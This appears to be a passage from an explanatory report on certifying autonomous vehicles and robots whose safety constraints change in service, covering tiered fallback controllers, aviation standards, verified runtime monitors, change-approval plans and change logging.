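Engineers can also decide before deployment what the system should still guarantee when its main assumptions fail. In *Robust Degradation and Enhancement of Robot Mission Behaviour in Unpredictable Environments*, D’Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues ranked four models of a robot's surroundings and gave each its own requirement. The robot visits five regions, where it may receive rewards or suffer damage.

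| Tier | What the model assumes | What the controller guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The robot moves reliably and each region's reward is predictable | The robot repeatedly collects the main reward and at least one other |
| 3 | The robot moves reliably and the main reward appears within five attempts | The robot collects the main reward within seven actions |
| 2 | The robot moves reliably and the main reward keeps appearing eventually | The robot repeatedly collects the main reward and returns to base |
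| 1 | The robot may arrive in a neighbouring region by mistake | The robot avoids one specified type of damage |

If an event occurs that a tier's model excludes, the software disables that tier and continues with the tiers below. For example, if the robot heads for one region and arrives in another, the software falls back to tier 1. A laptop computed the whole set of controllers, with 2,427 states, in about three seconds. The team also ran a similar mission on a small humanoid robot, which recognised coloured balls as rewards.

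Each higher model is a narrowed version of the one below it, and each higher controller may do only what the lower controllers permit. The tier 1 guarantee therefore applies from the start of the mission, including while the robot is working in tier 4. Without this rule, a higher controller could lead the robot into a situation that the lower one can't handle.

The same rule would make the delivery vehicle slower even when its brakes work. If its lowest tier must prevent every collision with a stationary obstacle, even when the deceleration falls to 0.4 m/s², then with 20 metres of clearance the vehicle has to stay at or below 3.8 m/s from the start, because slowing down after the fault might be too late. Engineers could instead verify a weaker requirement, that the vehicle never hits a stationary obstacle at more than 3.4 m/s. This would allow a speed of 5 m/s, from which the vehicle would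 hit the obstacle at about 3.3 m/s. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the vehicle might hit.

Requirements do not always have an obvious ranking. *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance* (Morse, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2016) studies a simulated home robot that helps a person with memory loss. Combining six speed limits with ten time limits for reaching the person gives 60 possible specifications. One specification is weaker than another if it permits everything the other permits and more.

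The strictest combination was impossible to meet. With enough battery charge, three compromises were acceptable: a speed limit of 4 with a time limit of 4, 3 with 5, or 2 with 6. None is strictly weaker than another, because each lower speed limit comes with a longer time limit. Morse and colleagues preferred the slowest option for safety.

Each check took ten seconds to one minute on an ordinary computer. Checking all 60 combinations at each of the study's nine battery levels would take 1.5 to 9 hours, which is reasonable before deployment but far too slow in an emergency. The results also depend on the probabilities that engineers assign to the person's movements.

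A system can return to a higher tier if its surroundings start to match that tier's model again. D'Ippolito and colleagues do this by synthesising a new controller from the current state. But one normal observation is weak evidence that a fault has gone. A leaking brake, for example, may work well in one test and fail in the next.

If the assumptions of the lowest tier fail, the controllers guarantee nothing. Engineers could still limit the harm from the delivery vehicle with measures that do not depend on the brakes, such as a light body and a padded bumper.

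## What do certification and assurance cases require when constraints can change?

Even if the delivery vehicle detects its weak brakes, lowers its speed limit by the right amount and proves the new limit safe, its operators may not have permission to let it drive. Certification is an independent body's decision that a system complies with the applicable regulations. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a legal assessment, not a scientific one. A certificate means that the body considers the remaining risk acceptable, not that the system is guaranteed to be safe.

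The assurance case is the argument that engineers present to the certification body. It describes one system with one set of constraints. When a constraint changes, someone with the authority to decide has to establish whether the argument still holds.

### What the aviation authorities have published

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. In June 2026 it released a draft third issue of its AI concept paper, which adds guidance on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and on operations where the human user is remote or absent. The added guidance does not amount to permission for learning in service, because engineers can train a controller by trial and error in a simulator and freeze it before the first flight.

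EASA (2026) also summarised its approach for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September. The summary does not mention systems that keep learning in service, but such systems would find it hard to meet its general expectations. These include evidence that the system works safely within a declared operational domain, control over its configuration and a clear link from the evidence to the safety assessment. A vehicle that rewrote its own constraints would have to meet all of these expectations again after every change.

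The standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint process standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's slides from that month, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target publication date, but a paper from November 2026 still describes the standard as in development. EUROCAE has also planned a separate report, targeted for June 2027, on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. An applicant who wants to certify a learner that changes its own constraints therefore can't yet rely on a finished joint standard.

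In that November paper in *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) summarise guidance from EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). On their reading, both agencies put a learned component behind an independently designed monitor, bound it with hard constraints and keep a person supervising. These conditions apply to learned components in general, whether or not they are still learning. Grosvenor and colleagues have an interest in this reading, because their company builds a system on the same pattern. They argue that an AI may search for safe actions but must never decide what counts as safe.

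### The case for freezing the software

A strict reading of these expectations leads to the simplest policy, freezing every learned component before deployment. Its supporters reasonably argue that evidence applies only to the version that produced it. As EASA's summary points out, a machine-learning model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. If the data change, the old test results may no longer describe the system.

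The amount of testing shows how serious this is. Fisher and colleagues give a typical aviation limit for catastrophic failures of one in a billion flight hours. If the failure rate is constant and no failure occurs, testers need about three billion hours to be 95% confident that they have met it:

3 / 10⁻⁹ = 3 × 10⁹ hours

That is more than 340,000 years of flying, so nobody relies on testing alone to demonstrate such a figure. Demonstrating a far weaker limit, one failure in 10,000 hours, takes 30,000 hours without a failure. A fleet of 100 vehicles running day and night would fly those hours in 12.5 days. But if each vehicle changes its constraints every day, no version runs for longer than a day, and the hours can be added together only if engineers can show that the changes don't affect the failure rate.

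Learned constraints are also harder to trace. In ordinary software, a reviewer can follow each rule back to a requirement and ask whoever wrote it to defend it. A learned ban on slopes above 15 degrees might be based only on a few wheel slips on one afternoon. After an accident, investigators need to know which rules were in force and to get the same result when they run the same software on the same inputs. A fleet of 100 vehicles that each accept one change a day can go through up to 3,000 versions in a month.

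Independence matters too. If the learner proposes a change and the same software approves it, no outside body has made a decision at all.

However, a vehicle can change even when its software is frozen. Fisher and colleagues list assumptions behind current certification that may be false for autonomous systems: that the hazards are finite, that engineers can identify them beforehand, and that they stay the same throughout the system's life. The leaking brake violates the last assumption although the code has not changed. A vehicle with frozen software would keep obeying a speed limit that is now too high.

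Engineers can also do the learning on the ground, using service data, then test the result and send every vehicle the same update. This keeps most of the benefits of a fixed configuration and is probably the better choice for a fleet that returns to a depot each night. It is of little use to a vehicle that encounters a fault halfway through a mission and cannot contact its base.

### What a verified enforcement layer can contribute

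The enforcement layer makes it possible to rely less on evidence about the learner. In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, Brat and Pai (2023) state four principles for such a layer, as part of preliminary recommendations developed at NASA to inform the FAA and industry standards writers. The layer must be highly trusted. Its level of assurance must match the worst outcome it is meant to prevent, and must never be lower than that of the system it monitors. The monitored system must still be assured.

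The last principle limits how far a layer can simplify approval. An applicant cannot put an unexamined learner behind a good monitor and submit evidence only about the monitor. Brat and Pai cite a similar requirement in ASTM F3269, an industry standard for this type of architecture. It requires the designer to develop the layer's components to the level of assurance that the system safety analysis requires.

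A simple calculation shows what the layer can add. Suppose a learned controller issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours and the layer misses one such command in a million. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through once in a billion hours:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour

If 1% of the dangerous commands result from a sensor fault that also keeps the layer from detecting them, those commands alone get through at 10⁻⁵ per hour, 10,000 times the original figure. Brat and Pai therefore recommend that whatever makes the watched system fail should not also disable the monitor. In the F3269 architecture, the monitor receives only trusted inputs.

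Their other recommendations are hard to apply to a layer whose rules can change. Domain experts should validate the requirements from which engineers derive the monitor's specification. Engineers should be able to trace those requirements to the monitor's code and back. They should also verify that the fallback is safe from any viable state in which the monitor might trigger it. If a learner adds a rule, no expert has validated it, and it may trigger the fallback in a state that nobody considered.

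The two-layer design avoids much of this if the certified layer enforces only the fixed envelope. The learner's mission profile would then count as part of the less trusted system, and the safety argument would not rely on it. A mistaken profile could waste time or block a useful manoeuvre, but changing the profile would not alter the certified layer.

That arrangement works only if the safety argument doesn't depend on the inner rules. Any rule it does depend on, such as the speed limit near the school, has to go in the certified layer too.

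### Approving changes before they happen

A regulator could also approve a set of specified changes in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with predetermined change control plans. A plan for the delivery vehicle might let its learner choose any top speed up to 5 m/s, provided the clearance satisfies the verified formula. The regulator would review the formula, the proof and the checker once, instead of reviewing every profile. The plan would also need to state how the vehicle switches safely between profiles.

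The comparison with the FDA's plans no longer holds when no person reviews the individual change. Advance approval defines the acceptable kinds of change, but each change must still be checked to see whether it is one of them. For a speed or a clearance, the checker can compare numbers. If the plan allows a higher speed "after the brakes have recovered", the checker needs evidence about the brakes, and it could wrongly approve the change because a leaking brake passed one test.

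A reviewer might also notice something the plan left out. For example, a reviewer can object to raising the speed limit outside a school even if the plan doesn't cover schools. Reviewers can also notice trends. If a learner reduces the clearance twenty days in a row, each reduction may satisfy the plan, but a person would probably ask what the learner was responding to. Engineers can write rules to catch such trends, such as one that stops the learner after a set number of changes, but only for the patterns they thought of.

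### An assurance case that follows the system

In *How Do We Certify for the Unexpected?*, Rushby (2008) made an early argument that if some adaptation happens at run time, some of the assurance and verification should happen then too. Rushby called this "just-in-time certification". The paper was about software that helps an aircraft recover when the crew loses control, which is rare and hard to anticipate. Just-in-time certification would require the safety argument to state its goals and evidence explicitly, so that software could identify which evidence a change had affected.

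*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey which found that maintaining safety cases is largely manual, costly and prone to error. The survey also found that analyses of a change tend to overestimate its effects, so engineers repeat work that the change did not affect. The paper proposes an assurance framework that covers design, operation and later changes to the system.

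The case study is a wheeled robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. An enforcement layer puts the robot in one of three modes. In Patrol mode it moves at full speed. If the radiation passes one threshold, the robot slows down, and if it passes a higher one, the robot stops and waits for people to retrieve it. In both restricted modes, the layer ignores the operator's commands.

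The team checked the design with two tools. One confirmed that the model of the layer, with 209 states, never deadlocks. The other, PRISM, calculates probabilities, such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone or completes its patrol within five moves. A plug-in then turns the PRISM results into an assurance argument:

1. An engineer saves a file that lists the properties to check.
2. The plug-in runs PRISM on the corresponding model and extracts the results.
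3. It builds an argument with one main claim, that the system satisfies the whole set of properties, and one supporting claim for each property.
4. It links each supporting claim to its formula and its result.

This keeps the argument in step with the results, and it removes the errors people make when they copy figures by hand. It does not check that a formula means what the claim says. One property in the case study carries the description that warning-level radiation always triggers Caution mode. Its formula is:

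P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 & sw = 1)]

Here F means "eventually", rad = 1 is a radiation warning and sw = 1 is Caution mode. The formula requires only that, with probability 1, the robot is at some point in Caution mode during a warning. A robot that entered Caution mode for one warning and ignored all later ones would satisfy it. The claim will be stronger than its evidence until a person corrects the formula, however often the plug-in regenerates the argument.

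The plug-in also starts when someone saves the properties file. If a new constraint changed only the model, for instance by lowering a radiation threshold, the argument would stay out of date until someone saved that file.

Abeywickrama and colleagues propose labels that link each claim to a monitor during operation. If the monitor detects that an assumption is false, or if confidence in a claim falls below a set level such as 0.95, the software reopens the claim. After a change, it sorts claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and engineers plan new evidence according to its cost and importance. For the delivery vehicle, a measured deceleration of 0.5 m/s² would invalidate the claim about stopping distance. The claim that the vehicle's map of no-go zones is correct would stand, so nobody would have to recheck the map.

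The team has built only the design part. Engineers insert the labels and link the other verification tool's results by hand. Monitoring, updating the argument in operation and support for learning components are future work. The framework reserves manual review for high-stakes claims, which would usually include a claim about a loosened safety constraint.

The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States have published joint principles for AI. According to Abeywickrama and colleagues, these emphasise configuration management, drift detection and adaptive retraining over a system's life. These regulators are therefore at least considering systems that change after deployment, although retraining under configuration management is very different from a robot revising its own limits during a mission.

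### Can a system certify itself?

Fisher and colleagues proposed in 2018 that a system should assess whether it is still within the bounds under which people certified it. If it is about to leave those bounds, it should act to stop the problem getting worse. They state that they do not expect the system to re-certify itself, although the proposal's title suggests a machine that issues its own certificate.

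The software needs two models for this. A safety model, which engineers extract from the original safety case, records the assumptions, limits and planned responses to hazards. A self model describes the components and how each should behave. For example, if a sensor that should send 20 readings a second sends only 10, the software can conclude that the sensor is faulty, tell the operator, and rely on other sensors. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that the fault is often harder to detect when a sensor sends wrong readings at the right rate.

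In the delivery vehicle, the safety model would contain the assumption that the brakes deliver at least 1 m/s², and the self model would contain the latest measurement. By comparing the two, the vehicle can detect when its certificate no longer covers it, but the comparison does not authorise it to continue under a new limit.

A system that reverifies itself would go further, but Leahy and colleagues point out that engineers would have to verify the verifier too. If they use another on-board program for this, that program also needs verifying. Engineers can stop this regress by separating the search for a proof from the check. A large, unverified program can search for the proof, and a small program then checks each step. Engineers verify the small program on the ground, and nothing on board can alter it.

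This catches errors of logic but not a wrong measurement of the brakes. Leahy and colleagues describe a less ambitious goal that may be more practical, in which the system estimates how far a change has weakened its original verification and warns its users that it has become less reliable.

### Keeping the prohibitions separate

When the military buys autonomous vehicles, its requirements documents mostly specify what a system must do. In *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Fasano and Silva (2026) argue that programmes should give equal standing to negative requirements, which specify what a system must not do under any conditions. They consider undersea vehicles, which may operate for long periods beyond reliable communication.

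Their design puts the mission software in one container (a self-contained software package) and the prohibitions in another, called a sidecar, that runs beside it. Developers can then replace the mission software while the sidecar keeps enforcing the same limits. Each update must still be tested against those limits before use. Every prohibition should also be traceable to a hazard or a policy, which partly answers the traceability objection.

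In their thesis, Fasano and Silva applied the framework only on paper, to a representative undersea programme, and tested no algorithms, so there is no evidence yet about how well it would work at sea.

Absolute prohibitions can also conflict, like the mine pump's two rules, and the container does not check for conflicts. Engineers would still have to check the prohibitions together and rank them. Keeping them separate from the mission software makes this easier because the list is short and rarely changes.

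### Who approves a change when nobody can answer?

Fisher and colleagues describe PACT, a scale of autonomy that aerospace engineers use. At one level the system acts only if a person approves, and at the next it acts unless a person objects. The two levels can feel much the same when the radio link is good. If the link is down, nobody can approve or object, so the system acts only at the second of these levels.

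*Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a pilot doesn't answer an alert in a simulated aircraft. Software compares three navigation sensors and alerts the pilot when the one in use seems unreliable. For moderate errors, it learns from the pilot's replies whether to raise an alert. A coloured bar on the display shows what it has learned, with red for error levels that will trigger an alert and green for those that will not. If the pilot doesn't answer within five seconds, the software can switch to a better sensor itself, but only if the error is within the range set for automatic switching.

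The team also analysed a formal model in which the pilot fails to reply, and found a two-step violation in which the aircraft kept using an unreliable sensor although a reliable one was available. The requirement depended on the assumption that a pilot who receives an alert will always accept or reject it. When people are part of the approval process, their replies are environment assumptions, and engineers have to verify what happens when no reply comes.

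The display is a good example to follow for learned constraints because it shows the pilot the current rule, not just its effects. But the method also lets a pilot loosen a rule unintentionally, because the software learns to raise fewer alerts when a busy pilot dismisses several.

If nobody answers a request to change a constraint, the vehicle's response should depend on the change. If the request is to loosen a constraint, the vehicle can usually keep the existing one. If the request is to tighten a constraint because a brake has failed, waiting may be more dangerous than acting. The vehicle should adopt the stricter constraint at once, provided it can still perform its protected functions, and people can review the change later. If the fault has taken the vehicle outside its verified envelope, it should go to its fallback while it waits for an answer.

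An approval can also arrive after the change has stopped being safe. If signals take ten minutes each way, an approval reaches the vehicle at least twenty minutes after the vehicle sent the data it was based on. The approver should therefore attach conditions to the change. For example, a limit of 3.5 m/s could be approved only if a brake test in the past five minutes showed a deceleration of at least 1 m/s² and the vehicle is in the safe set for the new rules. On-board software can check these conditions just before the switch, and the approval should lapse if they are not met within a stated time.

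For operations with no human present, EASA's draft concept paper may also allow an independent system to do the monitoring a person would otherwise do. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters, reports that the draft calls this "delegated oversight". Such a system could approve learned changes, but it would need its own assurance case, and its approval would not make anyone accountable. EASA's September summary does not settle who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, and leaves regulators to ask applicants.

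### What the vehicle should record

Whoever approves the change, people will need to reconstruct it later. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose collecting the differences between model versions, the monitor logs, incident reports and the reopened claims after each change. For a learned constraint, a complete record would contain:

- the old and new constraints, and the versions of the envelope, the checker and the learner
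- the sensor data and reasoning that led to the proposal
- the result of every check, and the vehicle's state when the new constraint took effect
- who or what approved the change, under which conditions, and when it expires

With this record, engineers on the ground can run the same checker on the same inputs and confirm its decision. This restores much of the repeatability that regulators want, even if nobody can repeat the learning process exactly. The engineers can also test whether the checker would have accepted the change with slightly different data.

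The vehicle should also record rejected proposals. If a learner makes 500 proposals and the checker accepts one, that one may have passed only because an error in the data happened to favour it. A log that contained only the accepted change would not show the 499 rejections. Software outside the learner's control should write the log, or a fault in the learner could corrupt both the constraint and the evidence about it.

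A spacecraft or undersea vehicle has limited storage and bandwidth, so it might send a short summary first and keep the full data until it can transmit them or someone recovers the vehicle. If the log is full or damaged, the vehicle should still be able to tighten a constraint in an emergency, but it should not loosen one.
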